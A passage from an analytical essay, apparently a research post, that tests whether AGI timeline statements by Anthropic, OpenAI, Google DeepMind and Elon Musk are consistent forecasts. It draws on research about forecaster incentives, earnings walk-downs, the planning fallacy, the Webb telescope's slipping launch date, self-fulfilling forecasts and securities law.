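| 2024 | 2030 | 2027 | 3 years |
| 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2 years |
| 2028 | 2030 | 2029 | 1 year |

A forecaster might privately expect a milestone in 2030 but always announce a date half as far away. Her announced date would then move six months later every year, although she never changed her mind. Readers who knew her rule could double the announced wait to recover 2030, but others might mistake her for an honest forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate, whose date also moves later until the milestone is reached.

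### Publishing a change of mind in installments

A forecaster may also hold back part of each revision, perhaps to avoid looking fickle. Suppose that at each update she moves her published date only a quarter of the way to the date she believes. If her belief jumps from 2040 to 2032 and stays there, she publishes 2038, then 2036.5, 2035.4 and 2034.5. Each revision is three-quarters the size of the one before.

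If new evidence keeps arriving, her latest published revision is

rₜ = ¾ · rₜ₋₁ + ¼ · (latest change in her belief).

Changes in her belief are unpredictable, so her successive published revisions have a correlation of 0.75. That is nearly twice the average slope of 0.40 in the US corn forecasts, which was one of the larger figures in the studies that followed Nordhaus. Her published revisions are also too small, typically a little over a third the size of the changes in her belief.

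Readers can't tell from the published dates whether she is slow to change her beliefs or only slow to report the change. She would publish the same dates if she reported her beliefs honestly but each time moved them only a quarter of the way toward what the evidence supported.

Smoothing also doesn't explain every forecasting record. Halperin and Mazlish studied average economic forecasts from 89 countries and found that they moved too little when the outcome was a year away or less, but too much when it was at least two years away. The second finding is surprising because averaging usually makes forecasts appear to move too little. Most AGI forecasts are for dates more than two years away, so it would be risky to assume that forecasters are smoothing them.

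### What forecasters gain by misreporting

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who each combine a public expectation with private evidence. If the public expects AGI in 2040, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 2035.

Readers will eventually judge her skill by how close her private evidence came to the truth. If they think she is honest, they can work back from a forecast of 2035 to evidence that pointed to 2030. But she thinks 2030 is probably too early, so she would look better if readers believed her evidence had pointed to 2035, her best guess at the truth. She therefore publishes 2037.5, which is what an honest forecaster with that evidence would publish.

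This misleads only readers who take her forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if readers expect the trick, she can credibly convey only part of what she knows, such as that her evidence points to a date before 2040. Her forecasts then become vague but not biased.

A contest pushes her the other way. If the closest forecast wins and ties split the prize, a forecaster near the public expectation of 2040 has to split it with many rivals. Publishing a date slightly earlier than her honest 2035 barely lowers her chance of being right, and she would share the prize with fewer people. In a large contest with the numbers above, everyone gives private evidence a weight of 62% instead of 50%, so she publishes about 2033.8.

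Their model covers a single forecast, but it suggests how a series would drift. Once a forecaster's private evidence is at least as strong as the public evidence, both distortions shrink as her evidence gets stronger. Her dates would therefore drift away from the consensus if she is protecting a reputation, and back towards it if she is competing for a prize. Both distortions disappear if there is no public information. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, likewise found that people were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. So the incentive to stay near the consensus may be fairly weak for AGI, where the public evidence is poor.

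Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, analyzed 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that Business Week published between 1972 and 2004 to see which incentive is stronger in practice. The forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, when the honest weight would have been 0.13. A contest would produce this result, but so would overconfidence, since forecasters who overrated their own information would sincerely give it too much weight.

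Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, used successive forecasts to test whether forecasters revise strategically to appear skilled. Able forecasters tend to revise in a recognizable way, so a less able one who cares about reputation should imitate them before the outcome is known. Instead, the forecasts were biased towards the revision patterns typical of forecasters with large errors. In Marinovic and colleagues' summary, forecasters who made larger changes were less accurate, so someone faking skill should have made smaller ones. Ehrbeck and Waldmann concluded that their results fit errors of judgment better than strategy.

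In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont examined whether age affects how far forecasters stray from the consensus, which it shouldn't if they care only about accuracy. He used Business Week forecasts for 1971–92 by 118 economists and 15 statistical models, according to The University of Chicago Magazine. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate, which Lamont attributed to reputation.

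This result hasn't held up well elsewhere. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, contradicted it with data from an anonymous survey and attributed the disagreement to a difference in how the two surveys worked. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, found signs of strategic behavior in the Wall Street Journal's panel of economists but didn't confirm the effect of age.

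### The walk-down of earnings forecasts

The evidence is clearer for stock analysts, because researchers can see who stands to profit. Critics say analysts start with a high forecast of a company's earnings and then "walk it down" to a figure the company can beat. Managers can encourage this with hints, and investors tend to reward a company for beating the latest forecast, whatever the earlier ones were.

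Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, examined 53,653 quarterly results from 1984 to 2001. They split the quarters by whether company insiders were net sellers of shares in the 20 trading days after the announcement, and compared the two groups.

| Result | Insiders were net sellers | Other quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Company met or beat the final forecast | 66% | 54% |
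| Company met or beat the final forecast after a first forecast that was too high | 27% | 21% |

The second row leaves out quarters in which the first forecast wasn't too high. The companies whose insiders sold were also larger, faster-growing and more profitable, so they may have beaten forecasts for other reasons. The researchers controlled for these differences, and the timing also supports their explanation. In the 1980s, analysts' forecasts fell towards the actual figure but typically stayed above it. They began to fall below it only in the 1990s, when managers were receiving more of their pay in share options and a 1991 rule change let them sell shares sooner after exercising the options.

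The walk-down is predictable drift. Richardson and colleagues quote a 1998 Business Week article reporting that quarterly estimates for large US companies tended to start 5–8% too high, and that Wall Street allowed for this. So a drifting forecast doesn't necessarily deceive the people who use it.

### Dates that slip without a motive

*Backward planning* describes the planning fallacy as the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take while knowing that similar tasks took longer. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) studied it in people's predictions about academic and other tasks. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, 2008) describes one of these experiments, in which more than 100 psychology students predicted when they would finish two tasks that they expected to complete within a week.

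Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. To predict their own times, people imagined carrying out their plan and paid little attention to how long past tasks had taken. They also explained earlier delays in ways that made the delays seem irrelevant to the next task.

An honest planner can give the same dates as the speaker who announced the halfway point. Suppose a project will finish in 2030, but its manager always expects the remaining work to take half as long as it really will. In 2024 he expects the remaining six years of work to take three, so he announces 2027. In 2026 he announces 2028, and in 2028 he announces 2029, believing each date when he gives it.

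The same dispute arises over the costs of large projects. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and concluded that the low estimates were best explained not by error but by "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying." They argued partly that estimates would have improved over eighty years if the mistakes were honest, and they hadn't. Access Magazine (2016) answers that promoters may subconsciously arrive at the figures they need and then sincerely believe them. The experiments also weaken the argument that honest estimators would have improved, since people who explain away each delay can repeat an honest mistake indefinitely.

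NASA's James Webb Space Telescope has an unusually well-documented schedule.

| When NASA gave the date | Planned launch |
|---|---|
| Early plans | 2007–2011 |
| 2009 | June 2014 |
| By December 2014 | October 2018 |
| September 2017 | March–June 2019 |
| June 2018 | March 2021 |
| July 2020 | October 2021 |
| By December 2021 | December 2021 |

The early range comes from Space.com's *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope may miss March 2021 launch*. The June 2014 date follows from the 88-month delay that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) calculated in *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021). By December 2021 the delay was 90 months, according to GAO's *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* (2021). The planned launch therefore slipped by about seven months a year between 2009 and 2021, slightly faster than the dates of the speaker who believed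 in 2030.

The October 2018 date held for several years, according to another Space.com report, *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope Could Face More Delays and Cost Overruns*. But SatNews' *James Webb Space Telescope* (2014) shows that every element and major subsystem had been delayed during the previous year. These delays reduced the time NASA had set aside for unexpected problems, but a reader could not have learned of them from the launch date alone.

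Webb is an extreme case. The average delay across NASA's major projects in 2018 was 13 months, according to *James Webb Space Telescope, SLS Megarocket Drive Up Cost and Schedule Growth*, and Webb was the biggest reason the average had risen.

### Telling an incentive from an honest error

Dates alone don't distinguish the manager from the speaker, so other evidence is needed. The most direct kind is a record of what people privately believed when they gave a date. In October 2019, people working on the Webb program estimated that it had a 12% chance of meeting the March 2021 date, according to Techyes. Shortly before GAO published this figure, NASA's director of astrophysics told thousands of astronomers that the telescope was on track for that launch. The public date was therefore at odds with at least one internal estimate, but this doesn't prove that NASA intended to mislead, because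 it was already planning to choose a new date in the spring.

Another approach is to look for a bias that changes with the incentive, as the bias in earnings forecasts did in the 1990s. Flyvbjerg similarly predicted, in a chart that Sightline reproduces, that deception about public works becomes more likely as the political stakes rise. The chart only illustrates the idea, but researchers could test it by comparing projects that are alike except in their stakes.

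Outsiders' forecasts can also help show whether an incentive caused an error. If people with the same information and nothing to gain make the same error, the incentive probably isn't its main cause. If only insiders make it, the cause could be either the incentive or the planning fallacy, which Buehler and colleagues found in people's forecasts of their own work.

Anonymous forecasts have proved hard to use as a benchmark, though they should be more honest than published ones. Industry experts told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often give anonymous surveys the same figures they have prepared for publication. The researchers also found that forecasts in an anonymous survey were even more spread out than the Business Week forecasts. If people exaggerated only to get attention, one would expect the anonymous forecasts to be less spread out.

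None of these methods would expose promoters who have come to believe the figures that suit them. Their private notes would match their public statements, but their errors would still be larger when more was at stake. The same possibility makes it harder to judge forecasters whose work or funding depends on AGI being near, including the AI laboratories that announce their own dates.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

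Publishing a forecast could change when the milestone arrives. An early date for AGI could attract investment that speeds up research, or alarm governments into restricting it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public prediction can still prove correct once people believe it and react to it.

Let p be the published probability of AGI by the end of 2030, and let R(p) be the actual probability once people have reacted to it. A correct forecast satisfies

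p = R(p).

Suppose that publication attracts money, and that publishing a forecast of p makes the actual probability R(p) = 20% + p/2. The only correct forecast is then 40%. If publication instead provokes regulation, and R(p) = 60% − p/2, the correct forecast is again 40%. The table shows what happens if a forecaster first ignores the reaction, then updates each time to the probability that her last forecast produced.

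| Forecast | If it attracts money | If it provokes regulation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 60% |
| Second | 30% | 30% |
| Third | 35% | 45% |
| Fourth | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Eventually | 40% | 40% |

In the first case her forecasts drift upwards, as if she were updating too slowly. In the second they swing up and down, as if she were overreacting. She could avoid both patterns by allowing for the reaction from the start and publishing 40%, so the martingale property still applies to her. A single forecaster probably has much less effect than in these invented examples, but a widely quoted consensus could matter more.

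A correct forecast always exists if R changes smoothly, but may not exist if the reaction is abrupt. Suppose governments restrict AI as soon as the published probability reaches 50%. The true probability is 60% without restrictions and 20% with them, so any forecast below 50% is too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, similarly found that, in a general model of markets, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

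More recently, Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions affect events. These results are compatible if accuracy means being right on average over many cases. A forecaster who faced the 50% threshold repeatedly could publish just under 50% three-quarters of the time and exactly 50% otherwise. The event would then happen half the time, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Being right on average doesn't help much with AGI, which will arrive only once.

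There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose investors will pay for a huge research program only if the published probability of AGI by 2030 is at least 50%, and the true probability is 70% with the program and 20% without it. Either 70% or 20% would then be correct if published. A trusted forecaster could switch from one to the other without any news about AI and be right both times, as long as she hadn't expected to switch. She has a reason to publish 70% if she wants AGI sooner and 20% if she wants it later.

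## Can the dates announced by AI laboratories be held to the standard?

AI laboratories know more than outsiders about the next generation of models, and they have more to gain from announcing an early date. How much a reader can learn from an announced date depends first on what kind of statement it is.

| Kind of statement | Example | What can be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Target date | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Whether the company moves the date, and how often it meets its targets |
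| Forecast with a probability | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind: about 50% by 2030 | Whether the credence drifts in a predictable direction |
| Forecast without a probability | Anthropic: "we expect" powerful AI by early 2027 | Only what follows once the reader assumes a probability |

The martingale property applies directly only to announced dates that are forecasts, because a target needn't match anyone's belief. One company might set targets it has a 30% chance of meeting, to keep its staff working hard, and another might set targets it has a 90% chance of meeting, to avoid embarrassment. Both could announce March 2028, and neither would be inconsistent if it later missed the date.

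### Anthropic's dates for powerful AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term "powerful AI" and avoids "AGI". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do any work that a person could do remotely, and can carry out tasks lasting weeks without help. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He introduced this definition in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated it word for word in 2026, so his statements at least refer to the same milestone.

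| When | Wording | Period it points to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | 2026 or later |
| March 2025, blog post | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| March 2025, policy submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 or later |
| January 2026 | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | 2027 or later |
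| June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

The two statements from March 2025 concern the same document. Anthropic used the stronger wording in a blog post announcing its recommendations to the White House, and attributed the forecast to Amodei's essay, where he had written only "could". It used the weaker wording in the submission itself, Anthropic (2025). A reader of the blog post would conclude that the company thought powerful AI more likely than not by early 2027, while someone who read only the submission might think it gave this a one-in-four chance.

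Amodei's later forecasts count from the day he made them. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) introduced "1–2 years away" with the phrase "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", as though the forecast had not changed. But fifteen months had passed since that earlier essay, so the same wait now ended about fifteen months later. Five months after the January essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) again gave a year or two. The wait he forecasts has stayed roughly the same since 2024, while the calendar dates have moved later.

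That isn't necessarily an error, because an honest forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate may keep giving the same number of years remaining. His wording also became firmer. In January he allowed that powerful AI might be "considerably further out", and in June he called it likely within two years if existing trends continued. Someone whose credence in arrival by mid-2028 rose from 40% to 60% between those essays could have written both, but so could someone whose credence fell.

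Amodei has been more exact in conversation. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* summarizes his view in early 2026 as "just a few years away". He put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at about 90%, and described one to three years as more of a 50/50 hunch. These are the most useful figures he has given. If he still gives about 50% to "one to three years" in early 2027, his median will have moved from early 2029 to early 2030, and an interviewer could ask what probability he now gives to arrival by early 2029.

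Amodei (2026) gave no new date in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and he called for laboratories to slow down. Faster progress should bring an expected date forward and a slowdown should push it back, so readers can't tell from the essay which way his forecast moved.

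Anthropic can also change the date through its own decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A forecaster inside a laboratory should allow for such choices in advance. If she gives a 20% chance to a slowdown that would add 18 months, her expected date should be 3.6 months later than if she had ruled the slowdown out.

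### What would count as fulfillment

Ryan Greenblatt tried in late 2025 to make Anthropic's forecast precise enough to fail. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* lists three things that powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, should be able to do:

- automate AI research fully or almost fully, with progress at least as fast as human labor would achieve;
- do the same for remote scientific work at any given company in most relevant fields;
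- automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The second and third items don't require every job to be automated at once, since there may not be enough computing power. Nor does the company have to release the system. Greenblatt would consider the forecast clearly falsified if AI systems obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027, and he expected it to be falsified. He thought the first item would be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

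Greenblatt then had to guess what probability Anthropic meant. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while "could" suggests perhaps 25%. Anthropic also wrote in the submission that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029, and Greenblatt read that as perhaps 80%. He settled on about 50% for early 2027, compared with his own figure of 6%.

The choice greatly affects how much anyone should learn from the outcome. Suppose a reader initially gives equal credence to Greenblatt's 6% and to Anthropic's forecast.

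| Probability Anthropic meant | Reader's credence in Greenblatt's view if powerful AI doesn't arrive | Reader's credence in Anthropic's view if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 89% |
| 25% | 56% | 81% |

A miss would therefore be mild evidence against Anthropic even if Anthropic meant a 50% chance, and hardly any evidence if it meant 25%. Greenblatt likewise warns against updating too hard on one failure. But he also thinks people who made the forecast should admit the failure and revise their views, which they can't avoid doing if their figure was 50%.

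On the low reading, Anthropic can excuse a miss in 2027 by saying that it only meant "could", but it is then committed to a confident forecast for the following eighteen months. If it gave 25% to powerful AI arriving by mid-2027 and 80% to its arriving by January 2029, it placed 55 points between those dates. If mid-2027 passed without powerful AI, and without other news, its probability for January 2029 would have to be 55/75, or 73%. On the 50% reading, it would be 30/50, or 60%.

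Greenblatt found it unsatisfactory to wait until July 2027, so he worked backwards to what Anthropic should have expected during 2026. He compressed the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its length, which put powerful AI in March 2027. On that timeline, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost three times by June and about five times by September, and would fully automate their work by December. Greenblatt himself expected them to be only about 1.75 times as productive by the end of the year.

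Greenblatt relied mainly on METR's time horizons. The long-run trend pointed to 16-hour tasks at 50% reliability, and three-hour tasks at 80%, by the end of 2026. In May, METR reported 3.1 hours at 80% for the Mythos preview, so AI reached the three-hour mark more than seven months early. That removes part of his argument. The rest concerns what comes after good scores on METR's tasks. Work inside a company is messier, the best engineers are better than METR's human baseline, and the last few skills may be the hardest to automate. Greenblatt also thought it might take one to four years to get from automating engineering to building powerful AI. Even if AI had fully automated engineering at these companies by the end of 2026, he would have put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 below 50%.

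He also wrote down how he would revise his forecast. If AI was speeding up research engineers threefold by June 2026 and usually completing tasks that take several weeks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. If he would otherwise have lowered it to about 5%, his figures imply that he gave such fast progress a 10% chance (0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6%), which is a number few published forecasts let readers calculate. A consistent forecaster at 6% has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 15%, so his planned revision was well within the limit.

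### How far along was Anthropic in August 2026?

Anthropic has since published a measure relevant to the first item in Greenblatt's list. In September 2026, the company estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company arrived at the 26% figure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI. "Leading" is the second-highest level, at which the AI does most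 of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. More than 90% of the work was at least at the level below, where AI and people collaborate, and none was fully autonomous.

By Greenblatt's criterion, Anthropic's forecast was far from fulfilled in August, but the share of work led by Claude was rising fast. It had gone from 1% to 26% in six months, which multiplied the odds by about 35. If the odds grew by the same factor again, Claude would lead about 92% of the work by February 2027. Two data points can't establish a trend, and the hardest tasks probably come last. Claude would also still be working under human supervision, and only in AI research, whereas Anthropic's forecast covers most fields of intellectual work. But because the share could rise this quickly, a reader in December 2026 shouldn't treat 26% as proof that the forecast has failed.

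The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast. Greenblatt had calculated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because progress also depends on other things. So an overall speedup of less than two times is compatible with a very large speedup for engineers. METR later estimated an overall acceleration of about 1.9 times, which is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's median expectation for 2026 but doesn't by itself imply that powerful AI is a few months away.

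An earlier forecast by Amodei set a measurable milestone, but Anthropic reached it late, and it meant less for productivity than it seemed to. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Greenblatt judged that the first part hadn't come true by late 2025. Anthropic's own share was 80% by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Infobae reported in October that the share was above 90% in September, according to a securities filing. The forecast therefore came true about a year late even at Anthropic, the company best placed to fulfill it. Greenblatt had also objected to the measure, because Anthropic's employees were reporting speed-ups of only 20–40% when AI was probably already writing most of the code.

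### OpenAI's two targets

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced dates for two OpenAI milestones. The post, which Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*, makes fairly clear that these were goals. By September 2026, OpenAI aimed to have an AI system that could do the work of a research intern, using hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and by March 2028 a "true automated AI researcher". Altman warned that the company might totally fail. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates but was using them to plan.

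Altman gave OpenAI's goals partly in place of a forecast. When someone asked on the livestream when AGI would happen, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, and offered the March 2028 goal instead. Reporters treated the goals more like predictions. The Information described a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expected to have, and Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, wrote that the company was "tracking toward" both dates. The confusion is understandable, since a company that plans around a date presumably thinks it has a fair chance of meeting it.

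When the first date came, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, stated that the company had reached its goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The company also released some evidence. By mid-August, coding agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, and the median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day at public prices. Success rates on tasks had generally risen between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents were doing very little high-level planning. The definition allows for human direction, so these limits don't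 contradict the claim, but they do make "intern" a better description of the system than "researcher".

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. That is a good reason not to count this as a full success, but a weaker reason to think the claim is false. Months earlier, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. His opinion isn't independent, but he would otherwise be supervising the interns.

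Meeting one target is some evidence that OpenAI will meet the next. If a reader knew nothing else about how the company chooses its targets, Laplace's rule of succession would give the second a two-in-three chance of success. That is probably too high for the March 2028 target, because an automated researcher is much harder to build than an intern and the target was set more than twice as far ahead.

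OpenAI has kept the 2028 date. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* of their "internal belief" that by then "a significant fraction" of the company's research may be done by AI systems working with people. This is the nearest OpenAI has come to a forecast, and it describes something much weaker than a true automated researcher. In September the company restated the target in its original wording and reported "strong progress" towards it. Meanwhile, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had moved their dates for similar milestones earlier by a year or more. Someone revising an honest forecast on the same evidence would probably have moved it too. A target can stay the same because people have made plans around it, so we can infer little about what OpenAI believes from eleven months without a change.

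### Google DeepMind and Elon Musk

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given the most stable dates of any laboratory head. In May 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In March 2025 he said it was five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. That July, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he gave about a 50% chance by 2030, and at Davos in January 2026 he again gave 50% by the end of the decade. He has often recalled that in 2010 DeepMind's founders expected the project to take twenty years, which would also put its end in 2030.

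The 50% figure is a credence in a fixed, or nearly fixed, event, so the martingale property applies to it. The figure passes, but the test is very easy. If he gave a 2% chance to AGI arriving between the two statements, his second figure should have averaged 49%, and nobody would notice the difference in a spoken answer. The property doesn't apply to his range of five to ten years, because that range slides forward whenever he repeats it.

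Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has given several dates for AI that is smarter than any human.

| When | Musk's statement | Latest date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | Mid-2025 |
| March 2024 | Probably smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 |
| December 2024 | Increasingly likely by the end of 2025 | End of 2025 |
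| January 2026 | Perhaps by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 | End of 2027 |

Musk's date barely moved for more than four years, and it shifted by one to two years only after it had passed. A forecaster whose probability for 2025 was falling during the year would have said so before the year ended. Musk never said what would count as "smarter than any human", so even a miss is hard to prove. AI systems can now prove theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, but they still fail at some ordinary office work.

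He did give a probability for one of his forecasts. In December 2024 he said the chance that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030 was about 100%. Thirteen months later, at Davos, he said this would probably happen by 2030 or 2031. Suppose the first figure meant 99% and the second statement implied 80% for 2030. His credence that it would not happen by 2030 would then have risen from 1% to 20%, and a consistent forecaster who starts at 1% has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20%. No other statement by a laboratory head comes as close to failing a test outright. He probably didn't mean the 100% literally, in which case it wasn't really a credence.

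His newest claim should be easier to check. In November 2026 he said that his company's forthcoming Grok 5 would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK. That gives a named rival and a deadline in February 2027, though the claim would be easier still to check if he had named the tests.

### Do incentives explain the pattern?

Musk's and Anthropic's dates moved later, while OpenAI and Hassabis kept theirs. None of the four moved their dates earlier, even in 2026, when many independent forecasters did.

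Incentives to raise money could explain why the dates slip, since a speaker who habitually exaggerates will give later dates as the milestone approaches. Laboratories need money, and Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all moving ahead with plans to list their shares. Altman announced OpenAI's goals on the day the company completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's business depends on the promise of rapid progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as relying on AI that improves its successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

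But if this explanation were enough, Anthropic would have pushed early dates hardest just before selling shares to the public. Instead, Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, two months before the sale. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down the dangers of AI in its prospectus and tries to sound like a normal company.

Laboratories also address governments. Anthropic's strongest forecast accompanied advice to the White House, and Amodei's June essay accompanied a legislative proposal. An early date helps persuade officials to act soon. That motive would produce early dates even at a company that needed no money, and it could affect people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. Anthropic's leaders may also have wanted government action because they already expected powerful AI soon, and we can't tell from the dates alone whether the expectation or the wish for action came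 first.

Greenblatt knew of no one at Anthropic, other than Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, whose timelines were as short as the company's official one, though he thought many employees expected powerful AI only somewhat later. Employees see much of the same private evidence and many own shares, so neither information nor money fully explains why Amodei and Clark expected it soonest. Perhaps people with shorter timelines are more likely to start AI companies and to talk about their timelines.

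### How much weight should insiders get?

The case for listening to the laboratories has become stronger during 2026. Insiders may use a model for months before outsiders learn about it at release. Anthropic argues in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs more information about what happens there. Todd's comparison of forecasts with results found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic about recent progress, while nearly everyone else underestimated it. After METR's report from inside Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its AGI dates close to what Amodei had been suggesting. Outsiders closed most of the gap, though the laboratories' dates also slipped by some months.

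That falls short of vindicating the insiders, because outsiders could agree with them on a date that turns out to be wrong, and METR's evidence came from the company whose forecast it supports. An insider's advantage should be greatest over short periods, since seeing unreleased models helps a good deal in forecasting the next six months but much less in forecasting the next five years. The record on short forecasts is mixed. OpenAI met its eleven-month target by its own measurements, but Amodei's three-to-six-month forecast for code was about a year too early.

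A reader can give insiders some weight without adopting their dates. Take someone who in late 2025 found Greenblatt's 6% persuasive but thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic knew something that justified 50%. Her credence in powerful AI by early 2027 should have been

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 6% = 19%.

She should then have revised the 30% as evidence came in. The surprising acceleration of 2026 would have raised it, and the late arrival of 90% AI-written code would have lowered it. Revising the estimate this way is more useful than deciding once and for all whether laboratories are honest, because even an honest forecaster can be overconfident, and self-interest doesn't necessarily make a forecast wrong.

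### What securities law adds

American companies that sell shares to the public can face lawsuits over misleading statements, including some statements about the future. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 limits suits over "forward-looking statements", which include both projections and management's plans and objectives. The law therefore treats a target date and a forecast alike, though only the forecast expresses a belief about what will happen.

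The Act protects a company that already reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from private suits over such a statement in either of two main cases. The first is when the company labeled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. The second is when the person suing can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. The SEC can still bring a case.

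The protection doesn't extend to initial public offerings, so it didn't cover Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus the company filed in October. An older court doctrine can protect a forecast accompanied by specific warnings, and the prospectus has many, including about Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned opinions stated in this kind of document, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A company that put a date in a prospectus when its own staff gave that date a 12% chance, as happened with the Webb telescope's launch date, could face legal trouble even if its executives believed the date.

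Courts therefore examine whether the people who announced the dates had reason to know better, which outsiders can't tell from the dates alone. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which might contain the probabilities missing from its public statements. But the law doesn't require calibration or consistency, so an executive who sincerely believes every year that powerful AI is two years away has little to fear from it. The law may even discourage testable forecasts, because it is safer for a company to say that powerful AI "could" arrive, with a page of warnings, than to give a 60% chance that it arrives by the end of 2028.

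Most of the statements in these records also came from companies that weren't yet publicly traded. General rules against fraud in selling shares applied to them, but the Act's protection for forecasts did not. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, so its next restatement of a date for powerful AI could qualify for that protection. The Act creates no duty to update a forecast, so it won't oblige Anthropic to withdraw its March 2025 forecast if July 2027 passes without powerful AI.

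## What happens when the milestone is redefined between forecasts?

Dario Amodei has kept the same definition of powerful AI since 2024, so readers can compare his dates with one another. Other forecasters have changed the milestone as well as the date. The martingale property relates successive forecasts of one fixed quantity, so it doesn't apply across such a change. A shift in the date caused by a new definition isn't a sign of error, but readers can easily mistake it for a response to evidence.

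### Separating the definition from the evidence

Suppose a forecaster publishes her credence that milestone A will arrive by 2035, and a year later publishes her credence that milestone B will. Write p₀ for her credences at the first forecast and p₁ for those at the second. The published figure has changed by

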